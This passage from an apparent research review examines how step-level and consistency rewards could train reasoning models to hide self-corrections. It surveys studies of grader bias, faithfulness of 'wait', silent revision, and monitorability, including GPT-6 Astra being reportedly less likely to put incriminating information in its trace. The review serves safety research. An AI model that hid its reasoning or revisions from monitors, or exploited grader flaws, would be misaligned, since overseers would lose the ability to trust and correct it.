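| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.0007 | 0.00000001 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With the minimum, a trace that corrects its mistake scores the same as one that never recovers. The product is slightly higher for the corrected trace, but both scores are so close to zero that GRPO would treat them almost identically. The mean lowers the reward in proportion to the number of bad steps, although padding the trace with ten more good steps would raise it from 0.70 to 0.82. Scoring only the last step removes the penalty for corrected mistakes, but also for flawed reasoning that the model never fixes.

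One reason to use the product is that it gives the probability that *every* step is correct, if each score is the probability that a step is correct and the steps are treated as independent. This probability should be low for an honestly corrected trace, because the trace includes the original mistake. The purpose of monitoring, however, is usually to check whether the reasoning that still stands is sound, and the product does not measure that.

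Under the minimum and the product, the model also gets a higher reward for leaving a mistake out. If it changed its leading answer in step 6 without having written the mistake down, the grader would have no bad steps to mark. If every step scored 0.95, the reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.95 under the minimum and from 0.70 to 0.95 under the mean, but would stay the same under the last-step rule.

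No rule for combining scores helps if the grader treats every step after an error as wrong too. Such a grader would give 0.1 to every step from step 3 onwards, so the corrected trace would get the same score as the smooth trace to B.

Reinforcement learning can also use the step scores without reducing them to one number, as in the *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO, which adds up the normalized scores from each step onwards. If the scores in the group have the same mean and spread as those of the ten-step trace, the advantages with an accurate grader are:

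- −1.3 for step 3, where the mistake occurs
- +1.7 for step 5, which builds on the mistake but comes just before good steps
- +3.3 for step 6, where the model corrects itself

Training would discourage the original mistake and encourage the correction, as it should, though it would also encourage step 5. If the grader instead gave 0.1 to all the later steps, and the group's mean and spread stayed the same, step 6 would have an advantage of −7.6, and training would strongly discourage the correction.

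### The weakest link and withdrawn conclusions

Some newer work focuses explicitly on first errors. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) count a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct, so a trace that contains an error remains incorrect however it continues. They acknowledge that this definition excludes self-correction.

They train their grader without step labels. It estimates the probability of an error after each step, and training adjusts these estimates to match whether the final answer was right. Under the principle, the ten-step trace is flawed from step 3 onwards, but its training label is "correct" because it ends at A. A grader trained on many such traces might overlook mistakes that models usually correct.

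Jia and colleagues tested how much this kind of mislabelling matters by replacing 20% of the correct traces in a training set with flawed ones that were still labelled "correct". The grader's score for locating first errors fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, so a moderate amount of mislabelling had little effect on it.

An appendix to the paper proposes a way to handle corrections. A program would represent the reasoning as a graph that links each conclusion to its premises. When the model withdrew a conclusion, the program would delete it from the graph, and the grader would assess only what remained. A step would count as good if it lowered the estimated probability of an error. Step 3 would raise that probability, and step 6 would lower it by removing the reading in metres.

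Jia and colleagues report no experiment on this extension, which would need a reliable way to identify what the model has withdrawn. However, it would give the model an incentive to admit mistakes. If step 6 switched to feet without admitting the mistake, the reading in metres might stay in the graph and keep the error probability high.

### Relabelling mistakes that the model later corrects

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which automatic labels are too lenient toward corrected mistakes. In its method, a language model checks each successful continuation, which counts as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step being graded. The mistaken step then loses the credit it had received because the model recovered.

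This made the labels more accurate. Measured against human labels, their F1 score (which balances missed and false detections) rose by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. A grader trained on the corrected labels was also better at finding errors, averaging 44.3 instead of 30.4.

The relabelling applies to the mistake in step 3, so the correction in step 6 can still count as correct. But if the trace's reward is the minimum or product of its step scores, a more accurate low score for step 3 reduces the reward for the entire trace. Better step labels can therefore increase the penalty on a trace that honestly corrects a mistake.

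The method also discounts a continuation only when it corrects the mistake explicitly, so silent recoveries still count as successes. With hard labels, one remaining success out of eight is enough for a step to count as correct. If a model silently recovered from the mistake in half of its continuations, the eight would almost always include at least one silent recovery, and step 3 would keep its "correct" label. The grader would then learn to penalize mistakes that models openly correct more than mistakes that they silently work around.

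### Looking ahead, and checking for consistency

A step can look wrong when it appears but turn out to be useful. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its grader the later steps as well as the earlier ones. This reduced how often the grader put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% of cases to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalizing exploratory detours that later reasoning supported.

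This should help a model that tries an unusual approach, but the misreading in step 3 is a real mistake. Later steps reject it, so looking ahead should confirm its low score. It is less clear whether the grader would credit step 6. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also give the grader the verdicts on earlier steps, which could show that step 6 departs from reasoning already marked wrong. But the errors they planted in the training examples included steps that contradict earlier conclusions. For the reinforcement learning stage, they extended PRM800K's flawed solutions beyond the first error but kept only continuations with wrong final answers, which left that stage without examples of a successful recovery.

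*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) brings step grading closer to a consistency reward. Its grader first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it is inconsistent with the problem or with earlier steps, then uses both predictions to score the step. Separating the two kinds of error raised the grader's average score for finding the first error from 67.0 to 69.5.

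Taken literally, the consistency criterion counts against step 6 because it contradicts steps 3 to 5. A grader could make an exception for corrections, but it would have had little opportunity to learn to do so, because about 345,000 of the roughly 400,000 training traces came from PRM800K, where solutions end at the first error, before any correction.

Other step rewards measure progress instead of correctness. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it makes the correct answer more probable than it was after any earlier step. If the probability of A fell from 30% to 10% during the mistake and then rose to 80% in step 6, the correction would earn a reward. A late check that lowered the probability from 90% to 60% before restoring it would earn nothing. The method bases length penalties on each step's contribution, so it could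 discourage checks that confirm the answer, even though it rewards corrections that change it.

### What a biased grader might do to a model in training

Most of these experiments test how well graders find errors or choose answers. They show that some graders would put pressure on a model to avoid visible corrections, but they don't show how a model would respond. Yang and colleagues did not train a reasoning model against their grader, and Xie and colleagues left out reinforcement learning because they lacked the computing power.

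There is reason to expect models to adapt to a grader that marks down everything after a mistake. *VeriGate* warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic flaws in the grader without reasoning any better, and this would be such a flaw. A model could raise its score by making fewer mistakes, but also by keeping them out of the trace.

The model could also correct itself sooner. In the example with the runners, step 9 repeats the wrong calculation and rejects it, yet the step as a whole gets a 1. If a mistake and its correction fall within the same step, the grader may not penalize the mistake. How a program divides the trace into steps can therefore affect the penalty for an openly corrected mistake, and some of the pressure might produce quicker corrections instead of hidden ones.

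A reward for the right answer would limit the damage. If a developer added 1 point to the minimum step score when the answer was correct, the corrected trace would earn 1.10 and the smooth trace to B only 0.10. But on problems the model already solves reliably, there would still be pressure against visible corrections, as with a bonus for smooth text.

At least one study of training with step rewards, *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), tracks a self-reflection score, along with response length and repetitiveness, for different versions of its method. Its grader lowers the reward at the first error and keeps it low for the incorrect steps that follow, so how it scores later, correct steps is especially important. But a self-reflection score does not show whether the model's leading answer changed, so a fall in the score would not by itself be evidence of silent revision.

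## Do written changes of mind reflect real ones?

A reward that removes corrections from reasoning traces does little harm if most of those corrections don't reflect a real change of mind. Many don't, at least in the sense that the model writes "wait" and then arrives at the answer it already had. But models also hesitate more in writing when they are less sure internally, and some corrections do change the answer. The harm therefore depends on which hesitations and corrections the reward removes.

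### Most second thoughts end at the same answer

*First Try Matters* (2025) examines how models reflect on a candidate answer they have already reached. More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is odd if reflection is a response to difficulty.

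Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same repetitiveness in three mid-sized models. In 84% to 89% of traces, the models proposed only one answer, but they proposed it about five to nine times on average. They followed at least half of the proposals before the last one immediately with "wait", "but", "hmm" or a similar word.

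In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied more than a million traces and concluded that mid-trace shifts in reasoning are rare, seldom improve accuracy and don't become more frequent with training. They regard these shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning. However, accuracy reliably improved when they artificially triggered shifts when uncertainty was high, so reconsidering can help at the right time.

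These counts probably make real revision look rarer than it is. A reflection can't correct an answer that is already right, so few reflections will be corrective on problems that models usually solve. The share of traces with a correction can also be much higher than the share of reflections that are corrective. If a trace contained eight reflections and 2% of all reflections were corrective, about one trace in six would include a correction. Counting proposed answers also misses changes that happen before the model proposes anything. The ten-step trace, for instance, might name only one answer, A, at the end, and would then count as never having changed its answer.

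### What the model favors while it writes

Boppana and colleagues studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, as they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from a cleaned-up version of MMLU and mainly required recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At many points in each trace, the researchers estimated the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's internal activations, forced the model to answer early, and had a monitor judge from the text so far which answer, if any, the model was heading for.

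On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed together. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during a trace, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in that model.

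They then asked whether turning points in the text also occur when the model is certain. They picked out the MMLU traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and never fell below that level. This was true of 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table gives the number of turning points per step:

| Turning point | R1, steadily confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, steadily confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
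|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Turning points were roughly twice as common in the less confident traces, which suggests that they partly reflect real uncertainty. But the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. Across all traces, R1 averaged 0.038 turning points per step and GPT-OSS averaged 0.089. Combined with the table, these figures imply that about 15% of R1's turning points and 10% of GPT-OSS's occurred in steadily confident traces. Those traces contained only about 28% and 16% of the steps, so most turning points would have fallen in the other traces even if they were spread randomly across steps. The other traces also include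 some in which confidence stayed moderate, without a large shift.

Most of the turning points were reconsiderations, which are not always revisions. Backtracking was so rare in R1's traces that the rounded rates of 0.001 and 0.003 leave the true ratio uncertain. Question difficulty might also explain part of the pattern. A model that had learned to write more second thoughts on questions that look hard would produce more of them in less confident traces, whether or not it was reconsidering anything.

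Written changes of mind that occur close to internal shifts would be better evidence, but the results were mixed. The researchers defined an internal shift as a change of 20% in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for turning points in the text within ten steps. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before shifts, which may mean that writing the doubt down helped to cause the change. The results varied substantially with the window length and threshold.

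The probes may be part of the reason. They learn to predict a trace's final answer, which isn't always the answer the model favors at a given step. On GPQA-Diamond, the best probe for GPT-OSS was right only 51% of the time. Individual traces can still be convincing evidence of a real change. On a question about Python 3, R1 first favored an answer that would be correct in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

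In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also compared internal and written answers step by step, in nine models of up to 32 billion parameters. They estimated the probability the model internally assigned to the correct answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate had settled while the written deliberation continued.

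In 314 cases that Li and colleagues examined, the model's answer never changed during these steps. That result is close to true by definition, because the method selects steps where the internal estimate hardly moves. In a more independent test, replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. Li and colleagues also classify 5.2% of the mismatches between the internal estimate and the text as silent error correction, where the mismatch disappears without comment. But the text may only have started to match an answer that the model already favored, so this figure can't be read as the frequency of silent revision.

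### Less confidence produces more hesitation

Correlations like these don't show that internal doubt causes the hesitant words. Cheng and colleagues tested for causation by changing a model's confidence and observing what it wrote. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, then subtracted its average activations at low ratings from its average activations at high ratings. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that represents confidence, which researchers can add or subtract while the model is writing.

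Subtracting it at a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "wait" or a similar word by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. When the researchers kept adding it for the rest of the trace, the models proposed about four fewer answers and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

They caution that models may not normally rely on this direction as strongly as they do during the intervention. Even without intervention, all three models were more likely to write a backtracking word when their activations pointed toward low confidence. A "wait" can therefore reflect real doubt even if the answer stays the same.

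Doubt also seems useful early on. When the researchers slightly raised one model's confidence from the first word, its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they waited until it had written 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. The test has only 30 problems, so this is modest evidence, but it fits the idea that early reconsideration prevents some mistakes and later reconsideration often repeats work.

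### Does the answer depend on the written correction?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, approached the problem from the other side and measured whether a written step affects the answer. They slightly altered the numbers in one sentence of a trace, stopped the trace there and made the model answer. They did this both with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too. With *P* as the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace, the calculation is:

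necessity = *P*(earlier steps intact, this step intact) − *P*(earlier steps intact, this step altered)

sufficiency = *P*(earlier steps altered, this step intact) − *P*(earlier steps altered, this step altered)

True Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose altering step 6 of the ten-step trace lowered the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.3, and altering it when the earlier steps were also altered lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Necessity would be 0.6, sufficiency 0.4 and the score 0.5, so the correction would matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues treat steps with a score of 0.005 or less as decorative.

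On the MATH benchmark, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those written by the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. In another small model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A few steps have most of the effect on the answer, and they are scattered among others that have almost none. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from one model's traces, the model kept most of its accuracy.

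Some self-checks were decorative too. In one example, a model finds that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute", repeats the calculation with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of the check scored below 0.005. In another low-scoring passage, which the researchers label as backtracking, the model works out that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, then tries a second method without withdrawing anything. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and the breakdown by type doesn't show what proportion of all self-corrections are decorative.

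Models can also write a correct self-check and still give a wrong answer. The researchers planted errors in the earlier steps and selected cases where this happened. By changing the model's activations during the check, they got it to answer correctly in at best about 51% of these cases. Such traces show a correction that the model did not act on, which is the reverse of a silent revision.

However, a correction with a low score can still be sincere. If the model had already worked out the right units before it wrote step 6, altering the sentence might hardly affect its answer, so the score would be close to zero even though the sentence accurately described a change of mind. The True Thinking Score measures whether the text influences the answer, while a monitor mainly needs to know whether the text is true.

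If a consistency reward trains a model to stop writing corrections, the effect depends on whether writing them is what changes the answer. If it is, the model may keep its mistakes. If the text only reports a change that has already happened, the model is more likely to revise its answer without showing the change.

### Early repairs and late clusters

The timing of corrections can be informative even without looking inside the model. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces in which Qwen3-8B attempted 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line backtracked. The researchers grouped backtracks that began within 500 words of each other into bursts.

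Backtracking was normal in successful reasoning. On the 2024 problems, 77% to 80% of correct traces contained at least one moderately severe backtrack, compared with over 98% of wrong ones. Backtracks tended to come earlier in correct traces, after about 2,500 words instead of 3,500. The larger difference was in repeated and late backtracking. Correct traces averaged about 1.2 bursts of two or more such backtracks, compared with about 4 in wrong traces. In the last twentieth of a trace, a line was about six times as likely to contain a backtrack if the answer was wrong.

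Wrong traces had more bursts in all 11 other combinations of model and test examined, though the difference was smaller on GPQA-Diamond. Wrong traces are also much longer, but comparing the same relative positions within traces partly corrects for length. Hard problems produce more wrong traces and probably more backtracking, so difficulty may explain some of the pattern. Nobody checked the severity scores against an independent human standard.

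An isolated early correction is therefore no cause for concern, but repeated reversals near the end are a sign that the answer may be wrong. They are useful as a warning even if none of them fixes anything. If a reward removed these late reversals without improving the reasoning, the errors would remain and be harder to detect.

### Why counting "wait" is misleading

Searching for words such as "wait" is a convenient but possibly unreliable way to measure revision. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through 120 versions of open models and found that it usually comes from the training data. Many people had taken the word's rise during R1-Zero's training as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider.

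Researchers examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from a starting model that hardly used the word "wait". Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from other models' reasoning traces started using the word. In the open model OLMo-3, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a stage of training that included such traces.

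A model can also stop writing "wait" as its accuracy improves. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens and then trained it further with GRPO. Unlike some training methods, theirs didn't penalize the word. After 400 steps, the model wrote it zero times in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The researchers counted words, not changes in the model's leading answer, so this doesn't show whether the model had stopped revising.

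Where the word does survive, its meaning depends on the model. The researchers gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some containing a planted arithmetic error, and recorded how often it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences:

| Version of OLMo-3 | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

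The word "wait" is clearly related to errors, but it also appears after correct work. If one step in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error, and the rest would be false alarms. The same number of "waits" can therefore reflect many caught mistakes or a habit of checking correct work.

Counts also miss doubt that models express in other words. One model in the study hardly ever wrote "wait" but opened sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens. The settings used to generate text can change the counts too. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at one level of randomness and 76.5 times at a lower one, where it also hit the length limit more often.

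*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits in a model trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. The original model used a backtracking phrase in every trace. This fell to 13% of traces after it learned from a teacher model that used one in 11%. The teacher could see the correct product while writing, so it had little need to reconsider. When the researchers told the trained model to consider alternatives, it used backtracking phrases 2.4 times as often, but its accuracy didn't improve.

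When a language model labels the revisions instead, the result can depend on both the model and its instructions. Kou and colleagues compared two such judges with expert labels on 60 sentences from OLMo-3. According to the expert labels, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. One judge's labels showed a similar increase, but the other's showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. A developer relying on the second judge would have wrongly concluded that training was suppressing revision.

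### Which revisions are good evidence

A lone "wait" is weak evidence that the model has changed its mind. It is better evidence of doubt, since lowering a model's confidence makes the word more likely, but how much better depends on the model's training. A sentence that withdraws a specific claim and replaces it should be stronger evidence of a change, especially if the later steps and the final answer use the new claim. R1's correction about Python is an example. Even then, the text alone can't show whether the model changed its mind while writing the sentence or earlier.

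The absence of a written revision is even weaker evidence about whether a model changed its mind. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons in internal states instead of written steps. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps and later switched to another, and its accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was rejecting a superficially attractive choice. This model shows that useful changes of mind can happen without being written down, though models that write out their reasoning may behave differently.

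Most written second thoughts change nothing, but consistency rewards can still do harm by penalizing the minority that are real. A judge looking for contradictions has no reason to mark down a model that writes "wait, let me check" and confirms its answer, but it may mark down one that replaces a wrong figure with a right one. CoVo likewise ignores hesitation that leaves the leading answer unchanged but can penalize a real change of mind.

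## When the words of revision are penalized, does the revising stop or go silent?

At least one developer has trained a model with a reward that falls when the model's text contains words like "wait" and "actually". This penalty discourages visible second thoughts, though it is not a consistency reward because it ignores whether statements conflict. Other researchers have removed second thoughts from traces to save computing time. In both cases the words become rarer, and accuracy hardly drops where the researchers report it. It is less clear whether the models stopped reconsidering or continued silently, because none of these researchers appears to have checked for changes of answer that the text leaves out.

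### A penalty on "wait"

JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, released its Mellum 2 model in two versions. The Thinking version writes a reasoning trace before it answers, while the Instruct version is meant to answer directly. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes an early training run in which the Instruct version began to reason at length inside its replies. In a sample printed in the report, about numbers with 15 divisors, the model writes "wait" five times within a few lines. It rules out a case it has just raised and rechecks three numbers, but it doesn't withdraw any earlier result.

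To keep such deliberation out of the replies, they reduced the reward for a correct answer at three levels, with larger cuts for responses containing more trigger words. They did not apply this penalty to the Thinking version's traces on mathematics and reasoning tasks. It therefore never targeted a reasoning model's trace, although the text it did target served much the same purpose.

Kojic and colleagues compared mathematics responses from two training runs, both sampled near the end:

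| | Run without the penalty | Run with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger words per response | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Trigger words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |

Based on these figures, the average response shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. If the model had only replaced "wait" with a word not on the list, its responses should have stayed about the same length. It seems instead to have dropped much of the deliberation, or at least stopped writing it down.

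They describe the penalty without comparing the accuracy of the two runs. The finished Instruct version improved during reinforcement learning with the penalty, from 29.9% to 41.7% on AIME problems and from 73.0% to 80.5% on GSM-Plus, a set of easier word problems. So the penalty didn't stop the model from learning, but the run without it might have done better or worse. The Thinking version, which was free to deliberate, reached 58.4% and 87.0%. Its lead is larger on the harder test, as one would expect if written deliberation matters most there, but it also trained on harder problems and had more room to write.

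### What the penalty makes worthwhile

This penalty only reduces the reward for correct answers, and wrong answers get no reward. So unlike some consistency rewards, it can't make a wrong answer reached smoothly score higher than a right answer reached through a correction. In the ten-step trace, openly correcting an error and answering A would still get more reward than proceeding smoothly to B.

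The penalty can nevertheless favor early commitment when the reward is averaged over many problems. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and reconsidering would fix another 10% without spoiling any right answers. Suppose also that reconsidering in writing uses enough trigger words to cut the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.8. Four habits would then earn the following:

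| Habit | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders every answer in writing | 90% | 0.72 |
| Never reconsiders | 80% | 0.80 |
| Reconsiders in writing only when the first answer is wrong | 90% | 0.88 |
| Reconsiders every answer without writing about it | 90% | 0.90 |

A model that always reconsiders openly would get more reward by giving up the habit, even though its accuracy would fall. It would get still more by reconsidering only its wrong answers, if it could recognize them, which is roughly what the designers of such penalties hope for. Silent reconsideration gets the most reward, if the model can do it. The same penalty could therefore lead a model to commit early if it has to write in order to reconsider, and to revise silently if it can reconsider without writing.

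The strength of this pressure depends on how much the penalty reduces the reward, which isn't included in its description. The size of the reduction matters more here than in ordinary GRPO because Kojic and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all 16 attempts were correct, and 15 earned 1 while one earned 0.8, the penalized attempt's advantage would be about −0.2, compared with nearly −4 in ordinary GRPO. But the penalty can still determine what the model learns from problems on which all 16 answers are right, as a bonus for smooth text can.

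### Removing only the checks that confirm

A word list can't distinguish "wait, that was wrong" from "wait, let me double-check". In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to remove only reflections that affirm what the model has already written. They had a language model label the reflections in solutions to 500 math problems. Its labels matched human labels 80.6% of the time on 20 problems.

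Self-affirming reflections tended to open with a lower-probability word than other reflections did, because the model's probability was often split between reflecting and moving on. Liu and colleagues set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a chosen threshold. This intervention, which requires no training, shortened the output of five models by between 8.4% and 18.7%, with the largest cut in the smallest model. Accuracy stayed nearly the same or improved slightly.

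This method is more selective than the Mellum penalty, and it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that lowering a model's confidence makes "wait" more probable. If real doubt tends to produce a high-probability "wait", the threshold should let it through. But the probabilities for the two kinds of reflection overlap, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also remove other reflections. They argue that a necessary reflection can still begin with a different word. That would explain why accuracy holds up, but they don't report how many corrections survive.

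In one of the paper's examples, the word "Wait" marks a switch to a wrong answer, a signal that a monitor could lose. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The model begins to recount the books as two blocks, which leads to the right answer, 1,440. It then writes "Wait, but in the first approach" and returns to its earlier answer of 4,320. It declares this answer correct, but 4,320 includes arrangements in which the mathematics books split up the English ones.

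Liu and colleagues call this second "wait" a self-affirming reflection, and it does end by affirming the earlier answer. When they restarted the model from the same point, three of four continuations went straight to 4,320. So the model didn't need the hesitation to reach the answer, and removing it would not have changed the accuracy. But the hesitation also marked where two methods disagreed, and a monitor that saw it would have had a reason to check the answer.

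A general reward for brevity is even less selective, and evidently doesn't remove the least useful text first. Liu and colleagues examined models that other developers had trained to give shorter correct answers. These models condensed their working and chose more direct methods, but they often kept checking answers that were already right. With mild compression, responses to 6% of the questions became longer, in some cases because the model reflected more. Stronger compression did not stop the unnecessary checking, and it significantly reduced accuracy.

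### Cutting what comes after the answer

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, distinguish checks by their position rather than their wording. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, words for checking became more common both before and after the correct answer first appeared. Correct attempts also repeated their answers more often than wrong attempts at the same problem. Since GRPO rewards a successful trace as a whole, it can reinforce needless checking along with the reasoning that found the answer.

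Their remedy edits successful traces during training. It works as follows:

1. A program reads the trace sentence by sentence until it finds the correct answer.
2. From there on, it adds the words "Final Answer" after each sentence and lets the model finish. The first point at which the model gives the same answer and ends its reasoning becomes the place to cut.
3. The program removes the remaining reasoning, and the model writes a new reply. If the reply is correct, the edited trace joins the original in the training group.

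An edited trace scores 1, an unedited correct trace scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1. The original's lower score affects only the text after the cut, because the program excludes the shared beginning from the original's update. In the ten-step trace, the correct answer appears only after the units are fixed, so the misreading and the admission in step 6 would both remain. The method therefore protects a correction that leads to the right answer without having to identify corrections.

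The pressure against later checks is greatest on problems that the model already solves. If it gets all eight attempts right and the program shortens each one, the edited traces have an advantage of +1 and the originals −1. If only four attempts are right and the program can't correct the others, the four originals have an advantage of about +0.3, so training still slightly encourages their late checks.

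The method does discourage one kind of real revision. If a model reaches the right answer and then talks itself into a wrong one, the program can cut the trace at the right answer and reward the shorter version. The change of mind was sincere but mistaken, so losing it improves accuracy. But after many such edits, the model may learn to stop at its first answer even in use, when no program knows which answer is right, and so skip some checks that would have corrected a wrong one. Wei and colleagues report shorter reasoning with no loss of performance in mathematics, science questions and programming, so these lost corrections must be rare or offset by gains elsewhere. This fits the evidence that few reflections turn a wrong answer into a right one.

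A shorter trace may be less useful to a monitor even if accuracy is stable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes three test models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them because training had compressed its traces. The paper doesn't single out lost revisions as the reason.

### Can a model revise without writing?

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines a model that can reverse its preferred answer without putting the change into words. The model reasons in internal vectors instead of text, passing its internal state through the same four layers up to 30 times before it answers. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, the researchers could read its preferred answer after each one.

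The model reversed itself in 32% of cases and was more accurate in those than in the rest, but only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer. If the reported 34% advantage is relative, the model was right in about 39% of the other cases. The questions on which it reversed may have differed from the rest, so the comparison doesn't prove that reversing made it more accurate.

The study covers 260 multiple-choice questions and one model with 3.5 billion parameters, whose architecture makes it unusually easy to change an answer without writing down the change. An ordinary transformer passes through its layers only once for each token, but it can still continue a calculation while writing other text. The models that Phan and colleagues tested often reached right answers after leaving a planted error uncorrected. Neither result shows how often ordinary models change their own answers silently.

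OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence about the capacity for silent revision. It measures how well a model solves problems without a trace and how well it can control what its trace says. A model that can solve a problem without writing may also be able to notice and fix a mistake without writing, and one that controls its trace can leave the mistake out.

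The study finds that different parts of development affect the two abilities. Models get better at reasoning without a trace when their initial training gives them a lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

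Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because lower perplexity is a basic aim of model development. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December essay by draganover (2026), collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at working without written reasoning. Consistency rewards usually operate during reinforcement learning, so the stage of training that might reward a model for hiding its revisions can also make it better at controlling what it writes.

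### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These abilities became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The news site The Information reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but might have made its reasoning less visible. The technique, recurrent depth, lets a model process the same text several times before it writes the next token, much as the hidden-vector model does. OpenAI disputed the report, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. It accepted that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but denied that this was intentional or that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer.

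Safety researchers feared that other developers would take the technique further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored a 2025 paper urging developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Pachocki responded that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of the much older GPT-4's, and warned against a race into unmonitorability. If his estimate is right, Astra has far less room for unwritten passes than a model that repeats its layers 30 times, and the hidden-vector results provide little evidence about it.

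Nobody disputes that monitorability declined, and the two sides disagreed mainly about the cause. OpenAI itself stated in its safety overview that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline to several developments, including models that are much more capable without written reasoning and better at manipulating their own reasoning process.

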